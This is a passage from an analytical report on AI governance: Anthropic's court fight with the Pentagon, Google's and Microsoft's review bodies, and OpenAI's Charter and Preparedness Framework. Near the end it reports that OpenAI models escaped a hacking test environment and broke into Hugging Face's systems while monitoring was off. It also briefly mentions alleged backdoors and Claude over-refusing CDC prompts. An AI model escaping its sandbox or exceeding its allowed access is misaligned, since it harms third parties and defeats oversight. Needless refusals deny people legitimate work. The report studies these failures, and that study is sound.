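| Early ruling | Blocked the government's measures, March | Refused to suspend the designation, 8 April |
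| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September |
| Next step | Government said it would appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, 13 October |

Lin had already called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" in her March decision, which the LessWrong post *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* quotes. By August the government was left with only the claim that it could not trust Anthropic. Michael had written in a four-page memorandum that Claude might contain "hidden biases or backdoors" and that Anthropic could disable it during combat. But Anthropic cannot access a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

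Lin did not believe the claim. On 4 March, two days after the date on his memorandum, Michael had emailed Amodei a contract draft and written, "I think we are very close here". Other parts of the government were soon discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's newer model. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic, had denied Anthropic a hearing, and had exceeded their authority under the statute. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI supplier.

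The D.C. Circuit considered a broader statute. Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas held that the statute covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. According to Bot Mutiny, he wrote that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had said that it had no remote off switch. Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old one indefinitely. He also rejected the free speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential.

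The two courts disagreed about why the government acted. If Lin is right, the government punished Anthropic for criticising it publicly, and a company that kept the same restrictions quietly might have avoided punishment. The restrictions alone were enough to prompt the government's action if Katsas is right. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought "manipulate" required deception or subversion and did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

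The majority's reasoning might apply to the safeguards in a frontier safety framework, because a developer that trains a model to refuse help with biological weapons also shapes what the product will do for its customers. The government has not made this argument, and a court could treat a safeguard differently if the customer never disputed it. But Katsas's reading of the statute offers little basis for that distinction.

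Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending in late November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Lin's judgment was still in effect when the appeals court ruled (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Stanciuc's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* (2026) reported that the government planned to appeal the judgment.

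The practical result for Anthropic resembles the one MeriTalk described in April, after the two early rulings. Pentagon contractors may not use Claude in their work for the department but may use it elsewhere, and other federal agencies may also use it. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by September the Pentagon was preparing to move its classified AI work off Claude within weeks. Even a final court victory for Anthropic would not require the Pentagon to resume using Claude.

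### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI presumably accepted "any lawful use" language, since Hegseth had ordered it into every AI contract. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was criticizing a rival that had just taken his customer, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its own two restrictions on Claude Gov. Bullock saw some protection against domestic surveillance in the published part of the contract, but too little has been published to show whether Amodei was right.

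Google's April terms are easier to compare with Anthropic's policy because they cover the same two subjects. Anthropic's policy prohibited the uses outright, but a lawyer could read Google's "should not be used for" as a statement of expectation. Google's terms also do not specify who judges whether human oversight of a weapon is "appropriate". Google also gave up some technical control by agreeing to adjust its filters on request.

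The Pentagon had earlier wanted its suppliers to be involved in such questions. Biddle found that in its July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the department expected the companies to influence how the armed forces used their models, and that all four contracts provided for a two-way exchange of information. The Pentagon was apparently willing to take a supplier's advice as long as the supplier could not make it a contractual limit.

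### How the usage policy and the framework divide the work

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, deals with catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The Usage Policy covers other misuse. Both disputed restrictions belong to the Usage Policy, so Anthropic could have accepted "all lawful uses" without breaking a promise in its framework. Anthropic rewrote the framework that same February and needed no customer's consent to do so.

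The division is less strict in practice, because the framework depends on the Usage Policy for some of its safeguards. If a model could help with a biological weapon, Anthropic must be able to detect attempts to use it that way. It does so partly by monitoring for violations of the Usage Policy, which also helps enforce the policy.

On Claude Gov, Anthropic has the rule but not the monitoring. This may matter little for the threats the framework mainly addresses, because the Pentagon decides who can log in and terrorists are unlikely to get access. It matters more for misuse by the Pentagon itself, which the two restrictions addressed.

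Strict filters can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, presumably because questions about dangerous diseases can resemble those of someone planning an attack. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The government later cited the episode against the company, although Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the solution.

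### Why this list was harder to drop and easier to attack

Anthropic had tied its restrictions to its identity more closely than Google had. It told the court that removing them "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", and in January Amodei had published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" on the same subjects. After he publicly refused Hegseth, Anthropic could not have retreated unnoticed. Google had dropped its list quietly, when no customer was openly demanding that it do so.

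A contract term also provokes opposition that a statement of principles does not. In 2018 the Pentagon could ignore Google's list because it only affected which jobs Google would take. Anthropic's terms restricted how the Pentagon could use a product it already used, which gave it a reason to oppose them. An ordinary customer who dislikes a term can negotiate or leave, but the Pentagon could also invoke national security law against its supplier, under an authority that Anthropic's lawyer said nobody had used before.

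Anthropic gave the court evidence that its refusal could cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Mittelstadt's complaint that a code costs its signatory nothing plainly does not apply here. Some employees of Google and OpenAI filed a brief in 2026 supporting Anthropic, a competitor, whereas the employees who pressed Google in 2018 did so from inside the company.

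None of this lets an outsider hold Anthropic to its list. An American whom the Pentagon surveilled using Claude would probably never find out and, not being a party to the contract, could not ordinarily sue to enforce it. Anthropic could have granted the kind of exception that Michael described without telling the public. California's Senate Bill 53 now gives the framework somewhat more legal force, but that law concerns catastrophic risk, and the two restrictions that Anthropic defended were in a separate document.

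## Review bodies at Google and Microsoft

The Pentagon noticed when Anthropic enforced a contract term, but most decisions under AI principles and frontier safety frameworks involve no outside party that would notice. An employee proposes a product or a model release, and colleagues on a committee decide whether it may go ahead. Google and Microsoft have both run such committees since the 2016–2019 period, so we can check whether the same committees now apply their frameworks. It also matters what each committee may examine, who belongs to it, whether it can stop a project, and how much the public learns.

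### The board Google promised DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind, then a small London laboratory, in January 2014. The Information reported at the time that the founders had made an ethics board a condition of the sale. Google never published a list of the board's members, although journalists asked for years.

Hal Hodson reported in *1843* magazine in 2019 that Google and DeepMind had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" before the sale. Under the agreement, if DeepMind ever built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, the board would control it. DeepMind's three founders were members of the board.

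If Hodson is right, this board had more formal power than any later body at Google, since it could have taken control of a technology away from its owner. But that power depended on somebody deciding that AGI had been built, and people in the field still disagree about what would count. The board's secrecy also meant outsiders could not tell whether it did anything in the meantime. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended DeepMind's long attempt to win more legal autonomy, and that a board mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

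### Google's internal review, 2018

In the December 2018 post that announced the restriction on facial recognition, Kent Walker also explained how Google was applying its principles. A "responsible innovation team" of user researchers, ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers assessed projects first. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, supplied technical knowledge. A council of senior executives handled the hardest cases and those that affected several products.

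Google completed more than 100 reviews in about six months. The reviewers estimated the scale, severity and likelihood of the best and worst outcomes of each product or deal. Most projects passed. Google altered some. For example, it required researchers working on lip-reading software to explain the benefits for disabled people and the model's limits. It held back a small number, including a facial recognition service.

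This partly answers Mittelstadt's objection that developers had no proven way to turn a value into a decision. Google had a procedure, and after 100 cases it presumably had some precedents, but it did not publish them. Walker gave a total and a few examples, but did not say how many projects Google had refused or how often the executives had overruled the specialists.

The review could block deals. Reuters reported in 2021 that Google's cloud unit, after weeks of internal discussion, had turned down a financial firm that wanted to use AI to help decide whom to lend to. But the people who made the final decision also ran the business that would have earned money from the deal.

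### The external council of 2019

Walker had also promised an outside advisory group, and on 26 March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC). Its eight members included the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the former diplomat William Burns. They were to meet four times that year, discuss difficult questions under the principles, such as facial recognition, and publish a summary of their discussions.

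Google's employees objected mainly to Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 signed a petition to remove her over her statements on transgender people and immigrants. Less than a year after the dispute over Maven, some critics also objected to Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, withdrew within days. On 4 April Google told Vox that the council could not function as intended "in the current environment" and dissolved it.

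Google presumably wanted a range of political opinion, which is reasonable for a body advising a company with billions of users. But its employees thought some opinions should disqualify a person from judging whether a technology treats people fairly. A company that picks its own advisers will always face this sort of dispute, because its choices show whose objections it is willing to hear.

ATEAC would have been weak even if it had survived. It had no veto, and in four meetings a year it could have examined only a few of Google's cases, which the company was then reviewing at a rate of about four a week. Google said it would find other ways to get outside opinions, but it has not set up another external council with a public membership to advise on its principles.

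### The break-up of the Responsible Innovation team

Google's internal review lasted longer. By 2023 the Responsible Innovation team was carrying out more than 500 reviews a year, including one of the chatbot Bard, according to Sumability's *Google Restructures AI Ethics Team, Future Uncertain*, a summary of reporting by Wired. The team's leader, Jen Gennai, had helped write the AI principles.

In early 2024 Gennai left the post and Google split the team of about 30. Wired reported in *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* that 90% of the staff moved to trust and safety, the department that fights abuse of Google's services, while the rest stayed where they were. Nobody seems to have lost a job. But some of Wired's sources did not know how Google would handle future reviews under the principles, and a Google spokesman, Brian Gabriel, declined to explain.

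Google gave its reasons that April in *Building for our AI future*. It said it was investing more in testing within trust and safety, and moving another group, the Responsible AI teams in its research division, to Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". That reason is sensible, because a reviewer who sees a product just before launch can do little except approve it or cause an expensive delay, while someone working beside the developers can change the model.

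Google has continued to conduct reviews under its principles. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes expert reviews of AI launches "guided by our AI Principles", and an internal ethics review preceded Google's withdrawal from the drone contest in February 2026. Google no longer publishes a clear account of who carries out these reviews and who settles disagreements.

### Who decides under Google DeepMind's framework

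Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024, a month after the research teams' move, and described it as a complement to Google's existing responsibility practices, meant to allow innovation "consistent with our AI Principles". This description shows little about who does the work. Version 2.0, released on the day Google deleted its list of banned applications, contains better evidence.

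Under version 2.0, a model that reached an "alert threshold", a warning level set below the dangerous one, needed a response plan approved by "appropriate corporate governance bodies". Google DeepMind (2025) gave as examples its own AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. If the available safeguards were inadequate, the plan might involve "putting deployment or further development on hold".

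The Responsibility and Safety Council, which applied Google's AI Principles, also gained a role in applying the framework. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* calls it a "longstanding internal review group" that evaluates research, projects and collaborations "against our AI Principles". Its co-chairs were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, leads the AGI Safety Council, which deals with extreme risks from future systems and was to check periodically that the company was carrying out the framework.

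Even version 2.0 defined the councils' authority loosely. Its wording ("such as" and "and/or") left Google free to use any one of the councils, or a different body. Google DeepMind did not say what would happen if the councils disagreed.

Google DeepMind removed the names of all three councils from version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published that September, less than eight months after introducing them. In the new version, an unnamed "appropriate governance function" decides whether the case for a model's safety is adequate. The company also removed the sentence about putting deployment or development on hold.

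Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still does not name the body that decides whether a model's risk is acceptable. A model that has reached a threshold may be released externally "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable". A new section on governance refers to "a well-established and comprehensive internal governance structure" with legal, compliance and safety reviews, but identifies no committee or office. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls this section "thin" and notes how much still depends on Google's internal judgment. By comparison, Anthropic's framework designates a Responsible Scaling Officer, and OpenAI's has a Safety Advisory Group.

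In other respects the unnamed function has more duties than the councils had. Version 2.0 required approval only before a model became generally available. Version 3.1 also requires it before some uses inside Google, such as having a model automate AI research, once the model has reached the relevant threshold. This is an improvement, because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has access to it.

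The function's standard is flexible, though. Google DeepMind allows it to consider whether another company's model is equally capable and less well protected, because releasing another equally capable model would then add little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer followed it, the least careful one would set the standard for all. Google DeepMind also says that safeguards should be proportionate, "thus balancing safety with innovation", much as the first clause of the 2018 list weighed benefits against harm.

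The most likely candidate for the unnamed function is Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, which "approves model releases", according to a Google report. Google has not said that they are the same body, and it has not published the forum's members. The same report describes an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and members of Alphabet's board, which only offers "perspectives and recommendations".

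On 30 September 2026, Google announced that it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Readers cannot tell from the framework which body made that decision.

### The assessors move to global affairs

A few weeks before the Argon decision, Google also moved about 90 members of its AI Responsibility team from Google DeepMind to global affairs, the division in charge of lobbying and public policy. They test Google's models for risks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and study the psychological effects of chatbots, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

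Some staff feared losing access to the developers and some of their independence. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) adds that they worried about their ability to spot cybersecurity threats in new models. Darth Sahara reported that King, who leads the team, replied that its remit, staffing and access to DeepMind and computing power would stay the same, and that Google would continue to support outside publication. Google said it was bringing its safety and responsibility teams together to give them more influence over models and products.

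The move may make it easier for assessors to tell the laboratory that its model is dangerous, because they no longer report to its head. Banks separate risk officers from traders for a similar reason, but they do not usually have those officers report to lobbyists. The assessors' new division works to persuade governments that Google's models are safe, so it has its own interest in favourable results.

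The move also goes in the opposite direction from a 2024 transfer, which Google justified by the need to be near the developers. The old Responsible Innovation team had been part of global affairs too, so Google has now tried both arrangements, but it has published nothing showing which worked better.

### Aether and the Office of Responsible AI

Microsoft's arrangements have changed less. The internal committee that Smith and Shum described in their 2018 book was Aether (AI and Ethics in Engineering and Research). Microsoft created it in 2017 to advise its leadership, with members from research, engineering, law and other parts of the company. Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher who helped lead it, said in 2018 that the company had given up significant sales because of the committee's advice and had written restrictions into other contracts. Microsoft did not identify the customers.

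Aether could recommend that Microsoft drop a sale but could not cancel one itself. In 2019 Microsoft set up the Office of Responsible AI under Natasha Crampton to write company-wide rules and handle difficult cases. Microsoft lists Aether, the office and the senior leadership team as the three bodies that govern its AI work centrally. Microsoft's account of its internal projects also describes a Responsible AI Council above the office, led by the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and the company's president, Brad Smith.

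The office's main procedure is the review of "sensitive uses". Employees must report a planned use of AI if it could affect someone's legal position or opportunities in life, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. These criteria are broad, but the six principles did not specify any criteria for triggering a review. The office then sets conditions on the use, and it can refer hard cases to senior leaders. Microsoft counted about 900 such reports between 2019 and 2023.

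Microsoft turned its six principles into more specific duties in the Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook whose second version it published in June 2022. The Standard has 17 goals, each with requirements, and teams must complete an impact assessment early in a project. When it published the Standard, Microsoft also announced that it would withdraw a facial analysis feature that purportedly inferred people's emotions, and would require customers to apply for access to facial recognition. The company's principles had led, through a written rule, to the removal of a product, which critics had said would not happen. Microsoft alone still judged whether it had followed the Standard.

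### Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework

Microsoft published its framework in February 2025 and revised it a year later. The revised *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) cites a different source, "the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments" made in Seoul in May 2024. The dangers it covers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, owe little to the six principles.

The people who apply Microsoft's frontier framework come from the company's older AI programme. Frontier models were already subject to Microsoft's "comprehensive AI governance program" as well under the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025). Under the current version, staff test the most advanced models and rate each dangerous ability as low, medium, high or critical. A model rated low or medium may be released under the ordinary "Responsible AI Program requirements", but one rated high or critical needs further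 review and safeguards that lower the rating.

The staff then send a recommendation to the "Executive Officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance program (or their delegates)", who make the final decision. In the recommendation, the staff must argue that the remaining risk is low or medium, that the model's benefits outweigh it, and that Microsoft can release the model securely. The Chief Responsible AI Officer (Crampton's post) reviews any change to the framework before Microsoft adopts it.

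Microsoft does not name Aether, the Office of Responsible AI, sensitive uses or the Responsible AI Standard in its frontier framework. In its submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, however, the company presents the frontier framework's rules alongside the "restricted", "sensitive" and "unsupported" uses of its older policy. On its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* page, it also refers to a central oversight process that checks before release whether teams have dealt with the risks.

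Microsoft promises more than Google now does about pausing development. If it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce, it "will pause development and deployment" until safeguards improve. Google DeepMind makes continued development conditional only on adequate security for the model weights. Microsoft also puts its framework under board oversight and internal audit, and an auditor can at least check whether the officers received the required documents. It also protects employees from retaliation for reporting concerns.

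Microsoft's promise to pause still depends on its executives' judgment of what is "sufficiently" safe, and because the executives "or their delegates" can decide, it is harder to know whose judgment that is. Microsoft has not yet set any thresholds for two of the five abilities it tracks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, so the executives have no written standard for judging them.

### The GPT-4 test in India

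A review body's formal powers matter little if a product team can bypass it, as seems to have happened at Microsoft in 2022. A joint Deployment Safety Board, with members from Microsoft and OpenAI, was supposed to review OpenAI's most capable models before their release. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's approval.

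Kokotajlo had heard the story second-hand, and Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. It later confirmed that Bing had run small tests with an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. According to Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's directors had learned of the episode by chance, when an employee stopped one of them in a corridor.

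By then Microsoft had Aether, an Office of Responsible AI and a new edition of its Standard. Either Aether and the Office did not object to the test, or the team running it did not consult them. No serious harm is known to have resulted, but the joint board existed to judge beforehand whether such a test was safe.

The Frontier Governance Framework might not cover a similar case today. Microsoft applies it to models that fall under the new laws on frontier AI, and to other companies' models that it retrains using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. A model that OpenAI had built and Microsoft had only lightly adapted for Bing would probably fall outside it, and the decision would then fall under OpenAI's framework and Microsoft's general programme. The framework also does not define "deployment", so a product team could argue that a small live experiment does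 not count.

### Descent and independence

| Body | Mandate | Members | Power to stop a project | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ethics board, 2014 | Control of any future AGI | DeepMind's founders and others never disclosed | Reportedly yes, over AGI | Almost nothing |
| Google's internal review, 2018 | Projects and deals under the principles | Employees, with executives at the top | Yes | Totals and a few examples |
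| ATEAC, 2019 | Advice on hard questions | Eight outsiders picked by Google | None | Names and planned meetings |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Google DeepMind's work under the principles; response plans in 2025 | Employees; co-chairs named | Could refuse a response plan in 2025; now unclear | Mandate and co-chairs |
| AGI Safety Council | Extreme risks; response plans in 2025 | Led by Shane Legg | Could refuse a response plan in 2025; now unclear | Mandate and leader |
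| Launch Review forum | Google DeepMind's model releases | Undisclosed | Yes | Its existence and role |
| Aether, 2017 | Advice to Microsoft's leaders | Microsoft employees | None of its own | Occasional remarks by members |
| Office of Responsible AI, 2019 | Company rules and sensitive uses | Microsoft employees | Sets conditions; leaders settle hard cases | The Standard and yearly reports |
| Deployment Safety Board | OpenAI's most capable models | Microsoft and OpenAI staff | Yes on paper | Little before the 2024 reports |
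| Executive Officers, Microsoft's framework | Models with dangerous abilities | Unnamed executives or delegates | Yes | The procedure and summaries of results |

The continuity between earlier AI governance and the frontier framework is better documented at Microsoft than at Google. The executives who run Microsoft's existing AI governance programme also make decisions under the framework, which gives them a new set of dangers to consider. The head of that programme reviews changes to the framework, and the programme's ordinary rules still cover every model below the thresholds. There is no similar evidence that Aether's advice shaped the framework, although some Aether members may well have contributed.

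At Google, the Responsibility and Safety Council is the only body known to have carried over, and the company removed it from the framework's text after one version. Other bodies resemble earlier ones, but this is weaker evidence of continuity. DeepMind's ethics board and the AGI Safety Council were both meant to guard against the dangers of AGI, and Legg is a personal link between them, but no document shows that the council took over the board's powers. The executive council of 2018 and the Launch Review forum could both refuse a launch, but so could a senior committee in almost any large company. ATEAC has no successor, since the AGI Futures Council also gives advice but its members manage the company or sit on its parent's board.

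The newer bodies are hardly more independent than the older ones, although Microsoft's internal auditors and directors are separate from the teams that build models. Outsiders now also take part in testing. Google gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3 and obtained assessments from firms such as Apollo Research, but none of these testers has a vote on the release. The Deployment Safety Board came closest to giving outsiders a vote, but they worked for OpenAI, which had its own interest in the model's success.

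## OpenAI from the 2018 Charter to the Astra decision of 2026

OpenAI shared the Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, but its promises about its own conduct go back to April 2018, when it was a nonprofit laboratory with no commercial product. That month it published its Charter, a short statement of how it would pursue AGI, which it defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Much of the Charter resembles other companies' principles, including its promises to spread the benefits of AGI widely, do safety research and cooperate with other institutions. OpenAI also promised that in some circumstances it would stop trying to be the first to build AGI, and neither Google nor Microsoft promised anything similar.

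### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would turn into a race that left no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would therefore "stop competing with and start assisting" it. The details would depend on the case, but OpenAI suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

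The Charter's stop-and-assist clause is an if-then commitment, made five years before Anthropic built a policy out of such commitments. It includes a probability and a time limit, which Google did not attach to any of its principles that year. To keep it, OpenAI would have to leave the most valuable technology it could imagine to somebody else.

The trigger is less exact than it looks, though, because a better-than-even chance is an estimate and OpenAI did not name anyone to make it. If one respected forecaster gives a rival a 30% chance and another gives it 70%, whether the trigger is met depends on whom OpenAI asks. OpenAI would also have to find the rival "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", and it did not specify which values or how much safety it meant. A company that would rather keep going can find some fault with a competitor's safety record. The promise also covers only a project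 that gets close to AGI before OpenAI does, so OpenAI would not need to find fault with a rival if it believed it was in the lead.

OpenAI's promise to stop competing is clear enough, but assistance could mean anything from publishing useful research to handing over staff and computers, and the rival would have to want it. OpenAI did not say who would make the decision, commit to telling the public if it ever considered a rival under this clause, or set a procedure for changing the promise.

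Its interests have also changed. In the Charter, OpenAI said its "primary fiduciary duty" was to humanity, and in 2018 it had no shareholders who might object. By August 2026 it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and few investors would want it to help a competitor win. OpenAI is not known to have assessed any rival against the condition, so outsiders cannot tell whether it still takes the promise seriously.

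### GPT-2

OpenAI also predicted in the Charter that safety and security concerns would "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It acted on this in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible prose. OpenAI published a small version and withheld the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because people might use it to produce fake news, spam or impersonations. It quoted the Charter's prediction in the announcement, so there is documentary evidence that a statement of principles shaped a decision about a particular model.

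The company released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, it watched for misuse, and outside researchers studied how convincing people found the models' text and how easily software could detect it. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI had set no rule beforehand for which capabilities would lead it to withhold a model, and it did not say afterwards what finding would have stopped it from releasing the full version. It called the staged release an experiment, which was fair, since nobody then had a good test for the dangers of a text generator. But some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to attract publicity, and without a prior standard OpenAI could not easily show that they were wrong.

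Other people's work also weakened the case for waiting. In August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University published a model the same size as the full GPT-2, so by November OpenAI was withholding a model when anyone could already get a similar one. Withholding a model protects the public only while other developers withhold theirs, and OpenAI later wrote a clause about this into its framework.

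### The Preparedness Framework

In an update for the UK's AI Safety Summit in autumn 2023, OpenAI announced a "Preparedness" team to study catastrophic risks and a policy that would provide "a spectrum of actions" against them. It published the first Preparedness Framework that December, shortly after its board dismissed and reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* describes the framework's four categories of risk and its chain of authority, with the board at the top.

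The categories were cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI would rate a model low, medium, high or critical in each. It would release a model only if every rating was medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and would keep developing it only if every rating was high or lower. An outsider who knew the ratings could check whether OpenAI had followed these rules.

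OpenAI replaced this system in April 2025. It dropped the low and medium levels because, according to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), they had played no practical part in its work. Each remaining category has a High and a Critical threshold:

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps a novice create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a biological one without a person |
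| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of significant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without a person, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career assistant | Automates AI research fully, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

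At the High level, OpenAI must protect the model against theft and, for biological and cyber abilities, have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. If OpenAI uses a model with a High cyber rating on a large scale internally, it also needs safeguards against the model acting against its instructions. A Critical rating requires safeguards during development too, but in 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified them. For all three categories, it had to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI said it had no model at the Critical level and expected to update the framework again before it did.

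The revision changed OpenAI's release rule less than Fortune (2025) suggested. Fortune presented it as a loosening, because OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk" and would now release "high risk" models with suitable precautions. But the 2023 ratings for release took safeguards into account, so OpenAI could already release a dangerous model if its safeguards brought the rating down. The method for assessing safeguards changed more. OpenAI had been retesting the model with its safeguards in place to see whether it still performed dangerously. It now called this approach flawed, since a determined attacker might get around safeguards that a standard test does not challenge. It would instead assess each safeguard separately and form a judgment about the whole. The new method is probably more scientifically sound, but it gives outsiders less to check.

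OpenAI's 2025 announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, promised "stronger requirements" for deciding when a risk has been sufficiently minimised. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published at the time, praised the company for taking seriously the possibility that a misaligned model could cause harm inside OpenAI. It also objected that OpenAI had not stated how confident it needed to be in its safeguards, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

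OpenAI removed two subjects from the list. It made nuclear and radiological threats a "research category", which it studies without setting thresholds, partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. It dropped persuasion from the framework altogether. OpenAI now tracks a danger only if, among other things, it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the harm would be immediate or irreversible, which excludes a slow corruption of elections. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour and its ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying. As at Google, a concern that had been part of the company's own release decisions became mainly a rule for customers.

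Legal requirements have since led OpenAI to restore part of what it had dropped. In May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), to explain how it complies with California's transparency law and the EU's code of practice, and this document includes a section on harmful manipulation. OpenAI presents it as an addition to its existing policy, writing in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

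OpenAI took very little of the Preparedness Framework from its early promises. The framework opens with the mission of ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", in the same words as the Charter, but omits the Charter's promise to assist a rival. In its footnotes, OpenAI instead credits other companies' frameworks, noting that its two main internal documents, reports on a model's capabilities and on its safeguards, parallel Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. One listed safeguard, releasing a model to gradually wider groups of users, resembles the GPT-2 release, but any software company might have come up with the same idea.

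### Who decides, and what a rival can change

Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI managers, reads the reports on a model and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

The advisory group is well placed to know the facts but has little power to resist leadership's decisions. The company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. The framework also allows leadership to decide without the group's participation, so that the group cannot "filibuster". This leaves the board as the only body with formal power over the chief executive, and it would have to intervene after learning of a decision already made. The advisory group also recommends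 changes to the framework and leadership approves them, so leadership can rewrite the rules meant to restrain it, subject to the board.

OpenAI also said it might lower its own safeguards if another developer released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, reasoning that the danger would already be in the world. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. The clause is therefore narrower than Fortune's summary, which described a willingness to release a "critical risk" model if a rival had already done so.

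These conditions make the clause harder to abuse than Google DeepMind's similar allowance, which does not include a promise to announce its use. But one weakness is that OpenAI itself would judge whether releasing a second dangerous model made a meaningful difference. Withholding GPT-2 protected almost nobody once the Brown students had published their model, but a second model that can attack critical systems may still add danger, because it might be cheaper, easier to use or available to more people.

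OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter to help a careful rival that pulled ahead, while in its 2025 framework it reserved the right to take fewer precautions if a rival was careless. A company could consistently hold both positions, but only the later one is a concession to competitive pressure, and OpenAI worked out only that one in detail.

### Two events in July 2026

During an internal test of hacking ability in the summer of 2026, OpenAI models got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity. Another was an unreleased model that OpenAI has not named and has since deactivated, according to Fortune (2026).

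The framework did not cover this kind of event well. OpenAI had built most of its High safeguards for customers who might misuse a released model. It later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, but it had run the internal test without them. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, monitoring was not running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A framework based on capability thresholds depends on such estimates, since somebody has to suspect that a model is dangerous before the matching safeguards apply.

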